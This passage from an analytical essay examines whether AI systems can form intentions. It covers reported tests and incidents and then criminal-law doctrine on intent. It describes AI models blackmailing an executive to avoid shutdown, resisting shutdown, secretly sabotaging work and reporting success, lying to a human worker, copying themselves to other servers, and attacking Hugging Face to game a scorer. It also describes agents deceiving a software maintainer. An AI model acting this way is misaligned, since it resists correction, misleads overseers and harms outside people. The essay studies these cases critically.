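Mitchell is right that nobody seizes the world's resources to get a coffee. But someone sent to fetch one does look before crossing the road, and will walk around a person who is blocking the door. People stop at such modest steps because the coffee isn't worth much and they care about many other things, including the person at the door. Russell's robot is dangerous because it cares about nothing but the coffee. Mitchell's example shows that seeing the use of something, such as staying on, leads to extreme behaviour only if there are few competing concerns, which is close to Thorstad's point about the bank. It doesn't rule out a machine seeing the use of staying on.

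Whether real AI systems have enough to outweigh a goal that would lead to harm depends on how people train and use them. Mitchell herself accepts, much as Shanahan does, that a system that is only playing a role could still do catastrophic damage in the real world.

### Ordinary harm and takeover

Most of these objections are about takeover. Bostrom wants to show that disaster is the normal result of building a superintelligent machine, so his argument depends on a claim about nearly all goals. But a single possible robot that could plan harm would refute the claim that robots *cannot* do so.

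The medicine robot could do harm without wanting to survive or control anybody. As before, it values a full cabinet at 10 and the trip next door at −1, so it goes unless it values the theft itself below −9. It may have a better option, such as waiting for the pharmacy. If filling the cabinet tonight is worth only 2 more than filling it tomorrow, the trip gains it just 2 − 1 = 1, and even a small concern for other people's property would keep it at home. This example doesn't depend on what most goals have in common, so Dreamland and the rearranged values don't affect it.

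The harm might be a means or a side effect. If the neighbour came home early, the robot might lock her in the garden until it had found the tablets, as a means to filling the cabinet. If she had a stroke the next day because she had missed her dose, the stroke would be a side effect. The robot might have foreseen it and given it no weight, like the man who kept pumping poisoned water for his wages. Russell compares such side effects to what economists call externalities, such as pollution. They damage something that the objective leaves out.

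Thorstad's point about the bank applies to the medicine robot, because a robot that cared enough about the neighbour would leave her tablets alone. But he accepts that training will sometimes produce machines with somewhat mistaken goals, and that people will fail to notice. He describes a program whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down the forest when researchers moved it somewhere else. Thorstad reasonably says that such mistakes in simple systems are nowhere near enough to predict the end of humanity. But a household robot with a similarly mistaken goal could still take the neighbour's tablets.

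### Bengio's AI without goals

If the danger comes from combining intelligence with a goal, one solution is to build an intelligent machine that has no goal. In 2019 Bengio liked Russell's idea that an AI should be uncertain about what people want and avoid actions that might hurt them. In 2025 he and several colleagues went further and proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

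Such a system might predict a 90% chance that the pharmacy will have the tablets tomorrow. It would gain nothing from a full cabinet, so it would have no reason to send anyone next door. It also wouldn't need to stay on to see the outcome.

Keeping goals out may be difficult, however, because predictions can affect what happens. If the system announced that the pharmacy was about to run out of tablets, customers might rush to buy them and make the prediction come true. A machine rewarded for correct predictions could learn to make self-fulfilling ones, and would then be steering events. Its designers would have to train it so that influencing events did not increase its reward.

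People will want machines that act as well as answer questions. It would be easy to write a program that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to fill the cabinet, then carries out the action with the highest estimate. The predictor would still have no goal, but the program and the predictor together would have the same goal as the medicine robot.

Bengio and his colleagues therefore suggest using the predictor as a guard. Before an AI agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and would block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose the limit was 1%, and the predictor estimated a 30% chance that the neighbour would miss a dose if the robot took her tablets. The robot would have to stay at home, provided somebody had told the predictor to count a missed dose as harm.

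## What do tests and incidents show about why AI agents cause harm?

AI agents have attempted blackmail in simulated offices and attacked real computer systems. These cases show that an agent can do harm nobody asked for, but finding out why takes more work. Suppose the owner of the imaginary medicine robot comes to switch it off, and the robot locks itself in the garage. There are at least four possible explanations, and they make different predictions about when the robot would hide.

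| Explanation | When the robot should hide | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival drive: it wants to stay on for its own sake | Whenever someone tries to switch it off, even if the cabinet is full | Only something it values more than staying on |
| Means-end reasoning: it can't fill the cabinet while it is off | When the cabinet needs filling and nobody else will do it | Finishing the task, or a second robot that takes over |
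| Role-play: it behaves as robots do in stories | When the situation resembles one of those stories | A different setting, or a different character to play |
| Misread instruction: it thinks its owner wants the cabinet filled first | When two instructions conflict | A clear statement that the off switch comes first |

Since these systems have no bodily needs, the researchers' phrase "survival drive" would have to mean a final goal of staying in operation. The explanations can also be combined, because a robot playing a part could still reason about how to reach its character's goals. An experiment that changes only one condition helps to separate the explanations.

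### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which 16 models from several developers each handled email for a fictional company. In the version that Wolf (2025) describes in *When AI Agents Turn Rogue*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 was assigned to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down at five o'clock, and that he was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

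Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, the figure in the headline of Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original scenario, and in a rewritten version their rates were 9% and 1%.

Anthropic then varied the two pressures on the models. In a control version with no conflict of goals and no threat of replacement, the models just dealt with the emails. In another scenario, the fictional company changed its goals but didn't threaten to replace the model, and models from every developer leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. A survival drive can't explain those leaks, but means-end reasoning can, since the documents went to a firm that shared the goal the model had been given.

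Means-end reasoning has more difficulty explaining what happened when Anthropic removed the assigned goal and told the models that the replacement system shared their priorities. Most of them still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the description of the new system or reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that blackmail under the threat of replacement alone hinted at an instinct for self-preservation. Anthropic suspected several causes, including bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

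A misread instruction is a poor explanation for the blackmail, because the models still did it, though less often, when Anthropic added explicit warnings against this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. If the model had knowingly been playing a role, we might expect more blackmail when it said it was being tested. But it could have been continuing a story without recognising it as one, since a character in a thriller also believes that the danger is real.

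### Evidence for role-play

Anthropic's later work gives some support to this second kind of role-play. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude 4 read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how an AI behaves. They also considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other tasks. They now mostly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use.

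In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI another name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. A survival drive gives no reason to expect this difference. However, the result may only show that safety training had tied good behaviour to the name "Claude", so that a new name removed a restraint without giving the model a role to play.

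Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. We would expect this drop if the model had been following older stories, but also if the new ones taught it to care about something besides its task or its survival.

In another experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests. Misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical problems, worked equally well. Apparently the model needed reasons it could apply to its own case, which it didn't get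 from copying refusals. This fits Thorstad's point about why he wouldn't rob a bank.

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the original test. But the company had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* warns that good behaviour learned this way may not generalise. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

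### Newer models in newer tests

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that developers hadn't yet trained away. In one simulation, an AI agent helped run experiments at an AI company. Old messages showed that the agent had objected to a planned procedure because it would prevent a model from saying that it withdrew its consent. The project leader had overruled the agent and restricted where it could post.

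Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the procedure in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it had to be subtle. It arranged for the procedure to have no effect and reported that everything had gone well. The other eleven models interfered secretly in only one of their 220 runs, though many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 openly blocked or changed the work in 13 of its 20 runs.

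Role-play fits Gemini's behavior better than the other three explanations, because the researchers had given it a character with a history of objecting. Gemini can't have been reasoning from its assigned task, because it defeated the task. It hadn't misread its instructions, since it had correctly identified the decision as final, and nobody had threatened to shut it down. But training may also have given the model a real concern for how people treat AI systems, which isn't one of the four explanations. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to tell us much.

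An AI agent can cause harm with no goal beyond following instructions. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a man who was closing his company. At his request, it sent eleven investors a payout figure that his lawyer hadn't approved. Later it removed a $35,000 payment to him from the company's records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. This is close to what Kelman and Hamilton call a crime of obedience, and the man's motive is enough to explain it.

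Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They designed the scenarios to provoke failures and adjusted them against particular models, so a low score may only mean that they hadn't found what would provoke that model. They also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code for a software project. The agent may have been trying to change his mind and get its code accepted, or it may have been imitating the many people who have written such posts, and we can't tell which from one incident.

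### Will a model let itself be shut down?

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test with little fictional backstory. It gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

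Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because Palisade had told the models to finish a task and hadn't told them that allowing a shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they explained that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task. It still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

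Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports the results of 1,000 runs under each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Gemini is told that a shutdown may come and that it must comply | 84% |
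| Gemini is told that complying takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, but it is also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has finished the maths | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which Gemini complied immediately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted all other runs as failures, including many in which Gemini didn't sabotage anything and just tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful resistance.

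The last row is the most informative. It works much like Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention. Gemini stopped resisting once it had finished the maths, so it had apparently resisted in order to finish. If staying on had been a goal in itself, Gemini would have had as much reason to resist afterwards. LeCun had made the same point about the coffee robot.

The fourth row is also evidence against a survival drive, since a threat to wipe the model made no difference. The instructions that worked on Gemini also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, even when the DeepMind researchers tried them in their version of the test, so the exact wording evidently matters a good deal.

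Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In a third of the failures in the first condition, Gemini's written reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge, which gives their conclusion some support. In a comment under the article, one of the researchers compared Gemini's position to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle was to get the key without ending the game.

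Another commenter thought the instructions had never been very unclear. A third thought "instruction ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis, because the models do infer that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and allow it only because they currently give more weight to explicit instructions. If so, clearer instructions would fix one case at a time. They might stop a model from blocking its own shutdown, but not from reporting its user to the government.

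The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because both explanations predict that resistance will end when people make clear that shutdown takes priority. Neither explanation involves a survival drive. The researchers accept that a weak preference for staying on might exist, but say this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro blackmailed the executive in 95% of runs, yet it accepted being wiped and replaced in all 1,000 runs of the DeepMind test. o3 did the opposite, resisting most of Palisade's shutdowns but seldom resorting to blackmail. A strong drive to survive should have appeared in both kinds of test. These models may have had such a drive that was outweighed by other things, such as a clear instruction or a reluctance to blackmail. But then it is weak enough that the details of the situation decide what happens.

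### Did people supply the goal?

In an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, the science writer Amanda Gefter objects that stories about machines with a will of their own leave out what people told the machines to do. She examines two well-known examples. The first is a 2023 test in which GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told this story as evidence that AI can manipulate people.

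According to the transcripts, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person, said that it had a TaskRabbit account, and given it a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf and prompted it when it lost track. So GPT-4 didn't choose the goal or most of the plan, and the researchers had already told it to use a false identity, but GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself. The GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's published account of the test, says that when researchers prompted the model to reason aloud, it wrote that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Gefter regards the excuse as a statistically likely continuation of the text. That may be how GPT-4 produced it, but the excuse still served the goal by keeping the worker from backing out.

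Her second example comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Geoffrey Hinton had told an audience that a chatbot copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. In the transcript Gefter found, a person had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. The researchers also gave it an email saying the company no longer wanted this, and details of how it might copy itself. Hinton told her he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so the transcript may not be from the test he had in mind.

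Apollo's report, published in December 2024, acknowledges that the researchers' instruction strongly pushed the models towards their goals, but adds that models occasionally schemed when given a goal without that push. It also describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately doing badly on a test so that it could keep being helpful, a goal it had acquired in training and not from the prompt. Gefter is right about the transcript she quotes, but her explanation doesn't cover everything in the report.

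Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports an experiment that is harder to reconcile with her view. Researchers led by Dawn Song at Berkeley asked one AI agent to grade another. Some agents falsified the grades or secretly copied the other model to a different server, apparently to save it from being shut down. Song said that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other model, and that the agent learned about their relationship from documents. The researchers chose those documents, but nobody gave the agent the goal. A drive for its own survival wouldn't explain the behaviour either, because the other model was the one in danger.

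Gefter's objection is strongest against the idea that machines have a survival drive. It is a weaker reason not to worry, because a machine needs only a goal to work out ways of achieving it, and people give AI agents goals all the time. She concludes that we needn't fear machines that trick people to avoid being shut down "unless, of course, we tell them to". But in her own example, the researchers told the chatbot to promote renewable energy, and it copied itself to pursue that goal.

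### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through one particular weakness and bring back a string of characters, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI let two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research study the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

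OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They got into private database records and code repositories at Hugging Face and shared what they found with one another.

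According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR found that they attacked it mainly to find clues about how an automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the weakness they were supposed to use couldn't give them the flag, a problem that ExploitGym's creators estimate affects 30% to 40% of its targets. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking in, so they had little need for stolen answers. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way.

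OpenAI wasn't running any such check. METR thinks the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. They were after something that wasn't there, like the cat at the empty mousehole, and we can explain the attack only by what they believed.

This is good evidence of means-end reasoning. The agents wanted a pass, thought the scorer stood in the way, and attacked a company because it might hold information about the scorer. Their instructions clearly limited them to the specified weakness, and they discussed this rule at length, so they hadn't misread it. Many also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

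A survival drive explains very little of what the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or end their runs, because the results would help the others. Some tried to bring about a reset that would have set back their own memories, hoping to erase evidence of cheating. These sacrifices often gave up little. Agents who recruited volunteers looked for ones with little computing time left, and reminded them that they had already seen a flag and would fail anyway. Still, an agent that valued its own existence for its own sake would have had some reason to refuse.

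The volunteers also complicate the means-end explanation, because helping the group did nothing for an agent's own task. One agent called it altruistic to leave behind a script that would send information to the others, since the agent would no longer be running when the information arrived. Another put its own task first, withdrawing from a similar experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to work together in some settings. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

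Role-play is harder to rule out. The agents reacted to the discovery of the message board like characters in a film, and they organised themselves with owners, vetoes and deadlines, as people do in an office. But role-play doesn't explain why hundreds of them would spend days trying to find out how a test was scored, whereas wanting to pass it does.

### The British government's 122 runs

Later in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on a simulated network. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

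In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. According to Scientific American, AISI had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

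These actions came from 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, but that figure may exaggerate how readily the model behaves this way. Most of the actions were part of one agent's long effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left for others.

AISI says the agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genies who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. None of the reported actions was an attempt to avoid shutdown, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated system it was running in, so these runs are not evidence of a survival drive.

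A misread instruction may have played some part. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that such well-trained models needed to be told. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

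AISI can't yet rule out that the agent was role-playing, because it was inside a test and may have thought that the people it deceived were part of it. The evidence on this is mixed. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the targets were "in practice" real people and organisations. If the agent thought the maintainer was a fictional character, it was less ruthless than it looks, but he would have been in the same danger either way.

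### How good is the evidence?

Much of this evidence consists of what the models wrote before they acted, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and their explanations for wrong answers were plausible but hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had used the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

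The blackmailing models that called self-preservation critical may therefore have produced a reason for what they were going to do anyway. The same doubt applies to Gemini's remarks about puzzles, which support the opposite conclusion. The DeepMind study is more convincing because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, so the study doesn't rely on Gemini's remarks.

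The Hugging Face agents' reasoning deserves somewhat more trust than usual. They worked hard to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which they seem to have thought the scorer wouldn't check. Their reasoning also matches much of what they did over several days. But there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for METR's staff to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The copies often sided with the agent they were reading about, and METR can't rule out that some of them lied.

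The people who ran the tests also had a stake in the results. Anthropic designed the blackmail test, trained its models to pass it and reported that they had. DeepMind researchers found an innocent explanation for the behaviour of a DeepMind model. Gefter suspects a bias in the other direction, with AI companies exaggerating how dangerous their products are because fear is good advertising. Agreement between tests by different organisations is stronger evidence than any single test, and AISI plans to have METR review its incident.

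METR took no payment for its investigation, but OpenAI chose the period it covered, supplied the records and could remove confidential details before publication. METR admits it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators. Its remit didn't include how training had produced the agents' behaviour, and it couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. METR also had no way to give the same agents only tasks that they could solve honestly and see whether they still tried to cheat.

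## Can a system without desires have criminal intent in law?

If people had broken into Hugging Face's database, a prosecutor would have had to prove that they meant to get in without permission. Their motive, to find out how a test was scored, would have mattered much less. Judges have decided what counts as intention in many real cases, and their answers rely less on desire than the argument about robots implies.

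### Motive and intent

For most offences, the prosecution doesn't have to prove a motive. Suppose a husband smothers his dying wife because he can't bear to watch her suffer, and a robber shoots a guard to get at a safe. Their motives differ, but both men intend to kill, and in England both would normally be guilty of murder. Motive can still help a jury decide who committed a crime, and a judge can set a shorter minimum term for a mercy killing.

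A good motive doesn't cancel an intention. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites a 1960 case in which a man called Smith bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because that was his means of exposing corruption.

English judges have also separated intention from desire. In the 1970s case *R v Mohan*, Lord Justice James described intention as a decision to bring about the offence as far as one can, whether or not one desires the result. Lawyers often illustrate this with a patient who dreads having a rotten tooth pulled but intends to have it done.

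How far this removes desire from the law depends on what "desire" means. The patient does want to be rid of his toothache, and on the action-based theory of desire, anyone who decides to bring something about wants it in some sense. The cases show only that a defendant needn't like or crave what he intends, which counts against premise 1 if "motive" means a feeling such as greed or hatred.

### From purpose to negligence

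Lawyers call the mental element of a crime mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, has four grades of it. Suppose a man burns down his warehouse and a night watchman dies in the fire. The owner killed him *purposely* if causing the death was his "conscious object". He killed him *knowingly* if he only wanted the insurance money but was aware that the watchman was practically certain to die.

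If the owner thought somebody might be inside and went ahead anyway, he acted *recklessly*. The risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. If the possibility never occurred to him but should have, he was at most *negligent*.

English lawyers use the term oblique intent for something close to the second grade. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance. He doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

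The House of Lords settled the test in 1998 in *R v Woollin*. Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury it could infer intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The Lords thought this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Under their test, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

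### The robot in the neighbour's bathroom

Suppose for now that the medicine robot's predictions count as awareness. The table applies these grades to what happens when the robot takes the neighbour's tablets.

| Result | What the robot predicts | Model Penal Code | English law |
|---|---|---|---|
| It enters the house and takes the tablets | This is its plan | Purpose | Direct intent |
| The neighbour has no tablets left | Practically certain if the plan works | Knowledge | Oblique intent |
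| She has a stroke | Unlikely, but a risk it has calculated | Recklessness, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable | Recklessness, if the risk is unreasonable |
| She has a stroke | Nothing, because it never considered her health | Negligence, if a reasonable person would have | Negligence, on a similar test |

The second row matters for the charge because theft in England requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property permanently. The robot's owner is going to swallow the tablets, so the robot can predict that the neighbour won't get them back. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, however, the robot intends to take the tablets but not to leave her without any. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton tests two earlier definitions of the same general type on the Law Commission's bomber, and neither counts him as intending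 to kill the passengers. Such definitions may describe what an agent is trying to achieve, but they are too lenient for a criminal court.

A human burglar in the robot's place could still be guilty of attempted theft if the neighbour had taken her last tablet that morning. Like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, the burglar would be after something that wasn't there, but under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, an English court judges the attempt by the facts as the defendant believed them to be.

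### Ashton's definitions for algorithms

Ashton wanted definitions of intent that programmers could use to prevent crimes and courts could use to judge them, so he took them from case law and not from philosophy. On his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe the result or infer that it has happened.
3. By its own estimate, what it does can cause the result.
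4. It aims at the result, or it had other options that it thought less likely to cause it.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill. Otherwise, people could try to kill with impunity as long as they were unlikely to succeed.

None of this requires hunger, pleasure or consciousness. Ashton says the agent must prefer at least one state of the world to others, and a robot that scores a full cabinet above an empty one meets that requirement. The third condition is harder for some machines to meet. Programs trained by "model-free" reinforcement learning learn which actions score well without explicitly predicting what will happen. If the medicine robot learned this way to go next door, it may not have foreseen anything.

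The second half of condition 4 is too broad. Anyone who drives to work knows that the trip could cause a crash and that staying home would make one less likely, so by this test every commuter directly intends to crash. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting what courts do. If someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, we don't need him to tell us his aim. But that death is close to certain, unlike the commuter's crash. Without the clause, a court would need other evidence of the machine's aim, such as whether it gives up the trip when somebody else fills the cabinet.

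His definition of oblique intent covers side effects. An agent that intends a result *y* by doing *a* obliquely intends a side effect *x* if, by its own estimate, at least one of these probabilities is close to 1:

P(*x* given *a*) or P(*x* given *a* and *y*).

The second probability covers plans that may fail. Suppose the robot thinks it has only a 30% chance of finding the tablets. The chance that its trip will leave the neighbour without any is then also 30%, far from certain. But if the trip succeeds, her loss is certain, so the robot obliquely intends it. The same reasoning applies to a bomber whose bomb works only one time in ten.

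An agent has ulterior intent if it is already committed to acting a certain way in a particular future situation, and would intend the result when it acted. The intent to steal that makes a trespasser a burglar is an ulterior intent. A robot with a fixed policy of raiding the neighbour's bathroom whenever the pharmacy is shut would have ulterior intent as soon as it was built.

Ashton suggests that such a machine would already be committing a crime under the Criminal Attempts Act, and compares this to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed. This seems to go too far, because the Act requires more than preparation, as he explains earlier in the paper, and a robot standing in the hall hasn't even begun to prepare.

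### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, whose 2020 argument Ashton reviews, start from software rather than case law. Engineers have built programs based on Bratman's account of intention, with separate stores for beliefs, goals and plans. Suppose someone gives such a program fifteen minutes to find the cheapest copy of a song and buy it. The program adds each price it finds to its beliefs. When the time is up, it selects a plan to buy from the cheapest seller, and the selected plan is its intention.

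Lagioia and Sartor divide mens rea into knowledge and will. They argue that a machine can have knowledge if it takes in facts, combines them into a picture of the situation and predicts what will follow. It can have will if it commits itself to a plan because of its beliefs and goals. They conclude that a program that does both could have the mens rea for a crime.

The "desire" in such a program is an entry in a list of goals. The name proves nothing, since the program would run just as well if the programmer had called the list "targets", but the argument depends on how the entries work. A sceptic's better objection is that Bratman's theory and the artificial intelligence of the 1980s arguably influenced each other, as Ashton notes in a footnote. If so, it is less impressive that the software fits the theory.

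Most of today's AI agents aren't built like this either. An agent that runs on a language model may write a goal and a plan in its notes, but nothing guarantees that it will follow them, so a court would need evidence that the notes guided its actions.

In 2014 two artists in Switzerland set a program called the Random Darknet Shopper to buy things at random from an illegal online market. It bought ecstasy pills and trainers, but it had no more aimed to buy the ecstasy than the trainers. Swiss prosecutors considered charges and then dropped them.

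Ashton expects intention to be easier to prove in a machine than in a person. He quotes a trial judge who told a jury that it couldn't take the top off a man's head and look inside, and points out that we can look inside an algorithm. Looking inside works for a program with a labelled list of goals, but much less well for a large neural network, whose programmers often can't say how it reached a decision.

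### Could a machine be guilty?

Even if a machine can form an intention, lawyers disagree about whether it could be guilty of a crime. Melissaris (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, criminal acts, criminal responsibility*, describes the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's 2010 case for machine liability. Hallevy argued that AI systems can carry out criminal acts and form the knowledge that intention requires, so there is no conceptual obstacle to holding them responsible. He did not consider their lack of love, hatred or jealousy an objection, because few offences require such feelings.

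Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch proposed a narrower test, under which an AI system might be directly liable if its programmers had made it able to consider people's interests and the law, and it still acted as though these didn't matter. The medicine robot is probably innocent by this standard, since nobody made it able to consider the neighbour.

It would also fail the conditions in Hu (2019), *Robot Criminals*, under which a robot could be criminally liable only if it could make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. A robot that took the tablets and explained that its owner needed them more than the neighbour did might qualify. Hu thinks calling such a robot a criminal would condemn what it did and might relieve some of the victim's distress. The people who made, trained or owned the robot would remain liable for their own part, but sometimes no human is sufficiently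 at fault, and the victim would have nobody to blame if the robot could not be held liable.

### Does guilt require consciousness?

Pagallo, in *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, takes the standard legal view that consciousness is a precondition of criminal liability. He discusses two robots that Carson Reynolds and Masatoshi Ishikawa imagined in 2007. Picciotto Roboto is a security robot that takes part in a bank robbery only as a tool of the people who use it. The Robot Kleptomaniac has free will, chooses its own goals, and robs shops for batteries to recharge itself. Pagallo thinks lawyers should concentrate on robots like Picciotto Roboto for the foreseeable future.

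Reynolds and Ishikawa imagined a robot that is a criminal in its own right and gave it a need for batteries, which is something like hunger. This need works mainly in the robot's favour because, as Pagallo notes, one could argue that survival justified the robberies. Hunger is also more likely to earn a human thief a lighter sentence than to help convict him. The medicine robot has no such excuse, since it wouldn't have run out of power if it had stayed at home.

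Melissaris goes further than Pagallo and argues that a machine can't perform a criminal *act*. The law requires defendants to control their movements consciously, and he thinks many offences require more. Someone who commits fraud by claiming to be a rich man's heir must understand that his words describe a state of affairs, that another person may believe them and that the facts could be different. Melissaris calls this ability imagination and ties it to consciousness.

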